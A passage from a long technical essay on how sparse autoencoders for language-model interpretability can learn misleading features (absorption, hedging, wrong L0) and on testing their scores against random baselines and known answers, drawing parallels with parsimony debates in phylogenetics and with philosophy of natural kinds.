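If q is below ½, parsimony converges on the wrong tree whenever p² > q(1 − q). In the example, 0.16 is greater than 0.09. Parsimony can fail even when change is rare, if the branches are unequal enough. With p = 0.15 and q = 0.02, p² is 0.0225 and q(1 − q) is 0.0196.

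Biologists call this range of cases the "Felsenstein zone". *Phylogeny of Five Taxa in the Felsenstein and Farris Zones* (Lam, 2021) traces the name to the 1978 result. The "Farris zone" covers the opposite arrangement, where the two long branches do belong together. If A and B have the long branches in the example, the true split has a probability of 0.149 and each of the others has a probability of 0.043. Parsimony gives the right answer, but mostly because it wrongly counts separate changes in A and B as inherited.

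Felsenstein thought readers could take his result as a warning about parsimony or, if they found the conditions extreme enough, as a defence of it. He acknowledged that real characters are rarely independent or equally likely to change. The proof shows that parsimony can fail in this way but does not establish how often it does.

### A latent that misses "short"

The sparsity penalty can also make a wrong dictionary score better than the right one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of features in which one never occurs without the other. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose the model's activation for "short" is s + t, where s and t are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that represent "starts with S" and "short".

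The correct dictionary needs two active latents to rebuild s + t. The SAE can rebuild it with one if the "short" latent's direction becomes s + t and the encoder weights of the "starts with S" latent change from s to s − t. On "short", the "starts with S" latent's activation is then (s − t) · (s + t) = 0, so it doesn't fire. On any other word that starts with S, its activation is still 1.

The table uses the frequencies from the researchers' toy experiment, in which the general feature appeared in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%. The penalty is the average sum of the strengths.

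| Dictionary | Strengths on "sand" | Strengths on "short" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | S 1, "short" 0 | S 1, "short" 1 | 0.30 |
| Absorbed | S 1, "short" 0 | S 0, "short" 1 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so reconstruction error can't be used to identify the correct one. A penalty that also counts the length of each direction raises the absorbed solution's score only to 0.27. In the toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on 100 million activations made from four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed solution when one occurred only alongside another.

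The error was milder when the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time. The general latent still fired on inputs that had both, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

The researchers then looked for absorption in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for a word's first letter. One SAE had a latent that looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" fired instead, and its direction included a small part of the "starts with S" direction.

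Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. Once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part from that latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using "starts with S" on this word and that the SAE had moved it to a different latent. But the test depended on knowing which words start with S, and for an unfamiliar category nobody would have a list of cases where the latent should fire.

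The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by others, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if the general latent is inactive and a single other latent clearly replaces it. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the measure to cases where the general latent fires weakly or several latents together replace it.

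For an auditor, absorption is worse than an obviously muddled latent because it is harder to notice. A latent for deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception even though its strongest examples all look right.

### Too few latents

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. A dictionary with fewer latents than features has a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. The reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, causes hedging.

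Suppose there is only one latent for the same two features. Ideally it would represent "starts with S" and ignore "short", which would leave an error of 1 on the 5% of inputs with "short", for an average of 0.05. If the latent's direction tilts towards "short" by about 13 degrees, the average error falls to 0.038, because the reconstruction of "short" improves by more than that of the other S-words gets worse. At this angle, the latent contains about a quarter as much of "short" as of "starts with S". The SAE trained on features with these frequencies learned about the same mixture. A heavier sparsity penalty didn't help, because adding some of "short" doesn't make the latent fire on any more inputs.

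This can happen even when features don't form a hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other.

To look for hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents and trained it on another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had been covering part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old one should lose that part. They therefore compared the old latents in the two versions, measured how much of the difference lay along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the result for random directions. The score was above zero for every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and was much higher at 4,096 and below.

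In one case, the single added latent came to fire on code that links a web page to its style sheet. The old latent that changed most along the new direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. This fits the explanation well. The overall scores are less certain because they are compared with random directions, which are a weak baseline. Learned directions tend to lie where activations vary most, so two sets of them could overlap more than random directions would, even without hedging. Directions from an unrelated SAE would be a stricter baseline.

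### Too few active latents

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature can learn latents that mix features together if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures.

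With L0 limited to 5, the wrong dictionary also had a lower mean squared error than the true dictionary (2.73 compared with 4.88). Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the true dictionary would look worse on such a plot.

Suppose features i and j are both present with strength 1, but the limit allows only latent i to fire. The error is 1, because j is missing. If latent i tilts towards j, with one part of j to ten parts of i, the error drops to 0.80. When i is present without j, the same tilt adds an error of only 0.01. The tilt therefore lowers the average error even if i and j occur together only a tenth as often as i occurs without j, and a smaller tilt would lower it even if they occurred together less often than that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, in a simplified SAE, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error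 when some inputs have more features than the limit allows.

In another experiment, an SAE started from the correct answer, but its L0 was set slightly too low and training moved it away. An SAE that started with a very low L0 didn't fully recover when its L0 was raised to the right value, though one that started with too high an L0 did recover when it was lowered.

The proof leaves out the constants that real SAEs add to their sums, so it predicts mixing whenever features occur together, even by chance. But the researchers found none in experiments with uncorrelated features. A constant can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so mixing helps only if one feature's presence makes another more or less likely. Most features in language are probably correlated in this way.

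### Adding a model of how characters change

Felsenstein described another way of choosing a tree, maximum likelihood, that is consistent in cases where parsimony fails. The biologist writes down a model of how characters change, with unknown probabilities for each branch. For each tree, a computer finds the values that make the observed data most probable:

L = Π Pₖ^nₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability of pattern k under the model and nₖ is the number of characters that show it. The biologist chooses the tree with the highest L. In the example with two long branches, the true tree can account for the 124 characters that A and C share, because its long branches make separate changes common. With enough data, likelihood finds the true tree for any unequal p and q like these, provided the characters change as the model assumes.

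Felsenstein's version of the model assumes that characters change independently and all follow the same probabilities. He wrote that biologists would hardly ever have a model they could believe, because the interpretation of characters is so uncertain. He hoped for methods that would work tolerably well under many models, and thought parsimony might still be one of them.

Pattern cladists objected to putting any theory of change into the method. Norman Platnick argued in 1979 that a classification can test theories of evolution only if its construction is "independent of any particular theory of process". Colin Patterson, who devised the three tests of homology, likewise wanted any models to come from the data and not from the theory meant to explain the data. This worry is reasonable, because if a biologist assumes that all characters change with the same probabilities, the resulting tree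 is poor evidence that they do.

The main reply is that a model's assumptions still affect the result when they are left unstated. Parsimony treats a shared state as inherited whenever that reduces the number of changes, which leads to errors when independent changes are common. James Farris showed in 1973 that parsimony gives a maximum likelihood estimate if one estimates the states of many ancestors along with the tree. Felsenstein pointed out that each new character then adds new unknowns, so the number of unknowns keeps growing with the data. Biologists can also check an explicit model's predictions of how often every pattern should occur. Felsenstein said the complaint that his models were unrealistic "amounts to a confession of ignorance" and does not validate parsimony.

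Much of the disagreement is about the tree's purpose. Pattern cladists hold that the tree only summarises the characters. On that view, grouping A with C is a fair summary of 1,000 of them, and no further fact could make it wrong. The grouping is an error only if the tree is meant to show ancestry.

A dictionary with absorption likewise describes activations more compactly than the correct one, because it uses fewer active latents and loses nothing. But it is misleading about the model's use of "short", as the intervention on the model shows. Anyone who wants an SAE to reveal the model's own categories therefore can't treat the dictionary as only a summary of the data, as pattern cladists treat their classifications.

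### Choosing the right L0

Correcting L0 requires knowing how many features are normally present, which is part of what the SAE was supposed to discover. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate this number from the dictionary. They average the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of latent directions. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions overlap and the average rises. On the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

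For the middle of Gemma 2 2B, this measure suggested an L0 of about 200 to 250. Sparse probing also worked best in about this range. Most of the public SAEs the researchers checked had an L0 below 100. If the estimate is right, most of the latents in those SAEs are mixtures.

The method assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular. If a model represents spaniels and terriers by similar directions because it processes them similarly, the overlap is real, and a dictionary with less overlap could be less accurate. The method is also meant to find one L0 for the whole dictionary. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so one setting can be too high for some latents and too low for others. For some layers, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso advise using the measure mainly to rule out values that are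 clearly too low.

The first-letter experiments gave a different result. In the absorption study, the clearest single latents for first letters came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The researchers warned against treating these values as the best ones because the results varied by letter. The two studies also used different SAEs, and the later one let each probe combine 16 latents. Still, a setting that works well across many probing tasks evidently need not be the best for finding one latent per concept.

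### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each inside the next. The smallest might consist of the first 128 latents, the next of the first 512, and so on. Each must rebuild the activation without help from the latents outside it, and the loss adds up their errors:

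loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. Its squared error on "short" is then 1 if the S latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Because of this added error, absorption no longer lowers the total loss unless the sparsity penalty is very heavy.

On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features, while an ordinary SAE showed absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and did better at sparse probing and at removing a chosen concept, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered known synthetic features better than the other designs, though not perfectly.

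However, Matryoshka SAEs increase hedging. Like the single latent in the earlier calculation, the smallest dictionary has to account for "short" without a latent for it, so its S latent tilts towards "short". Chanin and colleagues therefore conclude that Matryoshka SAEs trade one error for the other.

One group of researchers proposes giving the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds some, so the right weight could make the two cancel. In a toy case with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect result. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These weights beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing and two other measures. Results on a test of removing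 misleading concepts improved with higher weights instead, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. They also show that one weight can't always cancel both errors for every feature, since the right weight depends on how often the features occur together.

Nesting relies on the general features being the ones that contribute most, on their own, to reconstructing activations. This is likely for something as common as punctuation, but less likely for a rare, broad category such as deception, which may contribute too little to be included in the small dictionaries. In the largest dictionary, latents for specific forms of deception could then still absorb the general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that, even with nesting, different training runs and sparsity levels may produce different latents.

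Platnick's objection applies here too. If researchers train a dictionary to have general and specific latents, finding both is weak evidence that the model organises its features that way. An ordinary SAE isn't neutral either, because its sparsity penalty favours specific latents that also encode the general feature. Interventions on the model, like the one on "short", can help decide between the two dictionaries because they measure what the model does with a feature.

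## Tests against chance and against known answers

Interventions produce scores too, and a score means little until researchers know what a category with no information would get. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an extreme example from physics. Researchers often require a simplified description of a system to predict its own future. A description that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly, because zero always follows zero. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contains no information about any of them.

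Researchers can check a test by applying it to something without real structure, which should score low. They can also apply it to a case with a known answer, where results closer to that answer should score higher. Both checks have exposed faults in the standard scores for SAEs.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random ones. In the first, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder was trained to determine when each latent fires. In the second, the encoder's weights stayed random while the firing thresholds and the directions were trained. In the third, the "soft-frozen" SAE, the directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

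The researchers trained all of these on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B (12 and 19 of 26) and one layer of Llama 3 8B (16 of 32). The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. If the standard scores measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, the ordinary SAEs should have scored much better than the others.

The partly random sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored about as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Some latents in the partly random SAEs had convincing themes, such as future events and deadlines.

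The causal editing test checks whether researchers can change one fact without changing others. To make a model write that Paris is in Japan, they copy the strengths of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should still write that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

Each headline figure uses the partly random SAE that did best on that test. The table shows the separate results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs use BatchTopK, a version of TopK in which the number of active latents can vary between inputs.

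| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No partly random SAE matched the fully trained SAEs on every test. The one with frozen directions came closest on probing but did worst on editing. The one with a frozen encoder also did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Across both models, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs of each SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal. Still, the margins are small given that the other SAEs are partly random.

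### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen SAE can learn more than its name suggests. Training can move a latent from a random starting direction r to 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any unit vector perpendicular to r. If u points at one of the model's features, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing exactly at a given feature, but a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 could still be useful, especially as its encoder is free to learn.

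However, the researchers also raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves a cosine of at most about 0.31 for u. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the one-latent probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The probing and editing scores therefore depend little on how much of each direction is learned. The editing scores may be good partly because the test trains a mask to choose which latents to copy, so it can search tens of thousands of directions for a useful combination.

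Another weakness of the editing score is that an edit that changes nothing gets about 0.5, because it preserves all the other facts. One SAE with frozen directions failed completely on Llama 3 8B, with an explained variance of zero and a probing accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The trained SAEs for Llama and for the later Gemma layer scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines needed almost no editing ability to match them.

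In an earlier abstract, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised version, they present the results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs. The revised conclusion fits the baseline results better. Because the baselines score nearly as well as the SAEs, the tests are poor, but the SAEs' latents may still match a model's features. Researchers can't use these scores alone as evidence that they do.

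### Untrained language models

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with copies whose weights were replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

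For the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had similar interpretability scores, while the control with random tokens scored close to chance. For the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one.

A random network can do well because it still passes on information about the words in its input. Suppose an activation contains two units of "cat" and one of "happy". Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

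W(2 cat + happy) = 2 (W cat) + (W happy)

The directions have changed, but the result is still a sum of two features, which an SAE can find. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers can even make their input look sparser. They didn't determine which effect explains the results for language models.

A latent for the word "nature" may accurately describe a random network, because the network does pass information about that word through its layers. Comparing a trained model with a random network tests whether a score reflects what the model learned in training, not whether the latents are false.

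Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the latents. For each one, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation on its strongest examples. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of log 8. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In randomised models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. High entropy isn't proof of abstraction, however, because the control with random tokens also had high entropy.

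In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters blamed the scoring method. A latent that fires on one token is the easiest kind to describe and predict, so random networks can score well without having any more complex latents. One commenter argued that an SAE for a random network wouldn't have a latent that tracks a token's position in the text. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had compared trained and random versions of a one-layer model. The random version produced many single-token latents, but the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others.

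Heap and colleagues accept much of this. They claim only that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that SAEs learn anything extra from trained models, and they don't rule out that SAEs do.

The problem also occurs outside language. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) studies a network that analyses jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. The standard SAE scores didn't distinguish the trained network from an untrained one or from shuffled activations. The researchers shuffled the values of each of the 128 neurons separately among the particles, which keeps each neuron's range of values but destroys patterns that involve several neurons. They therefore also tested whether each latent has a causal effect, matches a known physical quantity and reappears with other seeds.

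### Counting false discoveries

The "dead salmon" in the forum thread's title refers to a 2009 study in which the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A few spots in its brain seemed to respond. A scan tests thousands of spots, so some will seem to respond by chance. The apparent response disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

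Large dictionaries have the same problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses it with knockoffs, a method that the statisticians Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015. Each real latent gets a fake one, called a knockoff, which is a column of random numbers that correlates with the other latents in the same way as the original. Generating the knockoffs doesn't use the labels, so a knockoff can't add any information about them.

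The researcher then trains one classifier on the real latents and the knockoffs together. If βⱼ is the weight the classifier gives to latent j and β̃ⱼ is the weight it gives to the knockoff, the difference is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are accidents. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, the researcher finds the smallest threshold t for which

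(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the latents with W ≥ t.

Enkhbayar applied this method to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. He tested the 512 latents with the highest average activation from an SAE with 32,768. With q set to 0.1, the method selected 129 of them at a threshold of 0.158. At most 11 latents can have had a W of −0.158 or less, since 12/129 is about 0.093 but 13/129 is just over 0.1.

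Unlike a simple correction for multiple tests, the knockoff method is unlikely to select a latent that predicts sentiment only because it usually fires alongside another latent. The latent's knockoff has the same correlation with that other latent, so it predicts sentiment about as well.

The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real latents. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but an SAE latent is never negative and is exactly zero whenever it doesn't fire. Because of this difference, the classifier might rely more on some real latents than on their knockoffs, so the share of false discoveries could be higher than 10%. Repeating the procedure with artificial labels that depend on a known set of latents would show how much the difference affects that share.

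Enkhbayar also describes the other 75% of the latents as noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. The method limits false discoveries, but it doesn't limit how many real ones it misses. Two latents that carry the same information about sentiment can make each other redundant, and a good latent for French wouldn't necessarily help predict whether a film review is positive. Even the selected latents predict labels that people gave to the sentences. To learn about the model, a researcher could instead use one of the model's own outputs as the label.

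### A test that empty latents fail

Some tests do separate real latents from random ones, as Klotz and colleagues' matching scores did. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* combines this kind of test with an intervention on the model.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented where the latent fired, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as usual. None of the 16 artificial latents, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real latents, passed this test.

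They then used new texts to test the 150 latents with the strongest associations in each layer, removing each one's contribution from the model's activations. A latent passed if this harmed the prediction of its own token significantly more than other predictions. Of the 405 latents that had a suitable control, 45% passed. The controls were latents that fired about as often and as strongly but had different labels, and only 0.5% of them passed.

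This is much better evidence than a high interpretability score, because the control latents could have damaged the model in the same way. It also shows that rejecting empty latents isn't enough to validate the rest, since all 405 had passed the association test and more than half failed the intervention.

Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the test. To check, the researchers calculated directions that should affect a chosen token. The test detected 90% of them in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, removing these directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity is unknown. When the researchers activated latents where they were normally inactive, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two interventions. Applying the same tests to SAEs with frozen parts would show whether the tests can distinguish learned latents from partly random ones.

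### Invented animals and laboratory viruses

Null models show what results a method produces when the data contain no real structure. Biologists made organisms with a known family tree to test whether a method finds structure that does exist.

In the 1960s Joseph Camin, a colleague of Sokal's at the University of Kansas, drew 77 species of imaginary animals called Caminalcules, 29 of them living and 48 fossil. He started from a common ancestor and changed the animals step by step, by rules he kept secret. When colleagues tried to work out the evolutionary tree, he noticed that the trees closest to the true one required the fewest evolutionary changes. In 1965 he and Sokal published one of the first parsimony methods, based on this observation.

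Sokal published the drawings and the true tree in 1983, after Camin's death, and used them to compare methods of classification. None reproduced the true tree exactly.

One objection is that Camin invented the animals' evolution as well as the animals. If he seldom drew the same change twice, parsimony would do well because of his drawing habits. Convergence might be more common in nature than in his drawings.

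David Hillis and colleagues answered part of this objection in 1992 with a real organism. They grew T7, a virus that infects bacteria, with a chemical that causes mutations, and split the population at regular intervals. This gave nine lineages with a known history. They then mapped where certain enzymes cut each lineage's DNA and used the maps to test five tree-building methods, including parsimony and UPGMA. All five found the correct branching order out of 135,135 possibilities. Parsimony also reconstructed the ancestors' maps with more than 98% accuracy.

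This was still a favourable case, because splitting the population at regular intervals avoids the very unequal branches that mislead parsimony, and the chemical caused mutations whether or not they helped the virus. In 1997 James Bull and colleagues adapted another virus, φX174, to high temperatures in several separate lineages. More than half of the genetic changes also occurred in another lineage. An analysis of the complete genomes produced the wrong tree, and the true tree fit the data significantly worse.

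The viruses mutated by themselves, but the researchers still chose the conditions, and the conditions determined whether the methods worked.

### Artificial activations

SAEs can also be tested on artificial activations made from known features. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, with 20 present on average. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and the correct L0.

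When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8, while an ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

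This result counts against the SAEs themselves because, unlike the comparison with partly random SAEs, it directly measures how well they recover features. TopK recovered the features when they were equally common, which also shows that the activations contained enough information to recover them.

On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with frozen parts again scored close to fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the artificial data. They may be right, but they rely here on the same scores they have shown to be unreliable, so we can't tell from this result whether TopK found more of Gemma's features than other designs did.

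The artificial data may also be harder than real activations in one respect. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1. If we measure a feature of strength 1 by projecting the activation onto its direction, 20 other features of the same strength add a typical error of √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45, which is nearly half the strength of the feature we want to measure.

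Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 present on average. The same calculation gives an error of about 0.21. Of the features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 family trees, where a feature can appear only if its parent does, and two features with the same parent can't appear together. Other correlations link features across the dictionary. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

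Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Their latents reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained with the correct labels. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost identically at similar L0. At higher L0, every design caught more cases of each feature but also produced more false alarms.

Unlike Matryoshka SAEs, matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. They select latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, matching pursuit's explained variance rose while its feature recovery fell.

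The ranking of designs isn't settled, even on this benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on it, and TopK did best and Matryoshka worst. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a feature and the nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison didn't include ordinary TopK, and the two studies used different training settings and measures of recovery.

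### What an artificial failure can prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower bound. Its features are directions by construction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument is reasonable if the artificial case is no harder than the real one. It is uncertain whether that holds for 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and nobody knows how much overlap, correlation or hierarchy would match a language model.

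The researchers go further and conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. The benchmark shows that SAEs can fail when the hypothesis is true, but not that the hypothesis is true of a language model. SAEs trained on language models might fail both because of their own flaws and because the hypothesis is false. An SAE with a quarter as many latents as there are features is also bound to be imperfect, although the researchers think better designs should handle this.

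Success on artificial data is weaker evidence than failure. An SAE might do well because the artificial features have the structure it was built to find, just as parsimony might suit Camin's way of drawing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark reproduces several results from language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs do well at probing but poorly at reconstruction. This makes the data more believable, but data with a different structure might produce the same results.

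### Testing the scores against known features

Researchers can also use artificial features to check which standard scores to trust. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared each SAE's scores with how well it recovered the features. He also included a perfect SAE made from the features themselves.

Sparse probing did fairly well. Its scores had a rank correlation of between 0.48 and 0.87 with how closely the latents matched the true directions, depending on the task and the number of latents. But when probes for single features used 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore rank SAEs roughly correctly and still give a mediocre one a nearly perfect score. This may be one reason Korznikov and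 colleagues' partly random SAEs did so well at it.

Two other scores did much worse at their standard settings. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether switching off latents can remove a misleading concept from a classifier. It ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category. It had almost no correlation with how well the latents matched the true directions.

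Both scores also failed a check that doesn't need artificial data. With 500 latents switched off, the scores fell as SAEs for Gemma 2 2B received more training. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both scores. These failures weaken part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which did well on tests of removing a chosen concept.

Even the better scores don't reliably detect small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Automated interpretability can't be checked against SynthSAEBench, because its artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

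### Board games

Board games offer known answers without artificial activations. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues used language models trained on lists of chess and Othello moves. The rules determine the position after every move, so researchers can check whether a latent fires exactly when a particular fact is true, such as a knight being on f3. The network learned its own way to represent the position, and researchers did not make its features perpendicular, sparse or hierarchical in advance.

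This test also passes a check against chance. Heap and colleagues note that SAEs recovered much more about the position from trained chess models than from models with random weights. They warn that chess may differ from language, where many concepts are rare. A useful chess concept, such as a fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the board-game tests also found no advantage for Matryoshka SAEs, whereas SynthSAEBench did find one.

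Board games still require researchers to choose the list of correct answers. The network that learned Othello represented discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Suppose an SAE had a perfect latent for "my disc is on this square", but researchers scored it against "there is a black disc on this square". If each colour held the square half the time, the latent would match the label on every black turn and never on a white turn, so its F1 would be only 0.5.

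## Whether there is one correct division, and how fine it should be

Scoring an SAE against the rules of Othello, or against a set of artificial features, assumes that the subject has one correct division. That assumption can fail even when every proposed category is accurate. A house sparrow is a sparrow, a bird and an animal that flies, and a list of correct answers could include any or all of these. Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of natural kinds, groups that reflect how the world is organised and not just the interests of whoever sorts it.

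### Three views of natural kinds

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill held in *A System of Logic* (1843) that "Kinds have a real existence in nature", but he thought that few groups qualify. White things share their colour, whatever follows from it, and almost nothing else. Samples of sulphur share endlessly many properties, most of which nobody could work out from the few by which people recognise sulphur. Mill counted only groups like sulphur as real kinds. Gilmour later treated naturalness as a matter of degree, whereas Mill saw a gap between sharing a few properties and sharing endlessly many.

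The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists stricter requirements that some philosophers add. Kinds should form a hierarchy, so that two of them overlap only if one contains the other. They should also have sharp boundaries. The chemical elements meet both requirements. No atom is partly chlorine and partly argon, because a nucleus can't have between 17 and 18 protons. "Blue" and "square" overlap without either containing the other, and blue also shades into green.

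The philosopher of science Richard Boyd (1991) proposed a looser view in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*. He defined a "homeostatic property cluster" kind by a set of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that make them do so. No single property is essential, so a three-legged albino tiger is still a tiger. Scientists have to find out which properties and mechanisms count, and the answer can change as they learn more.

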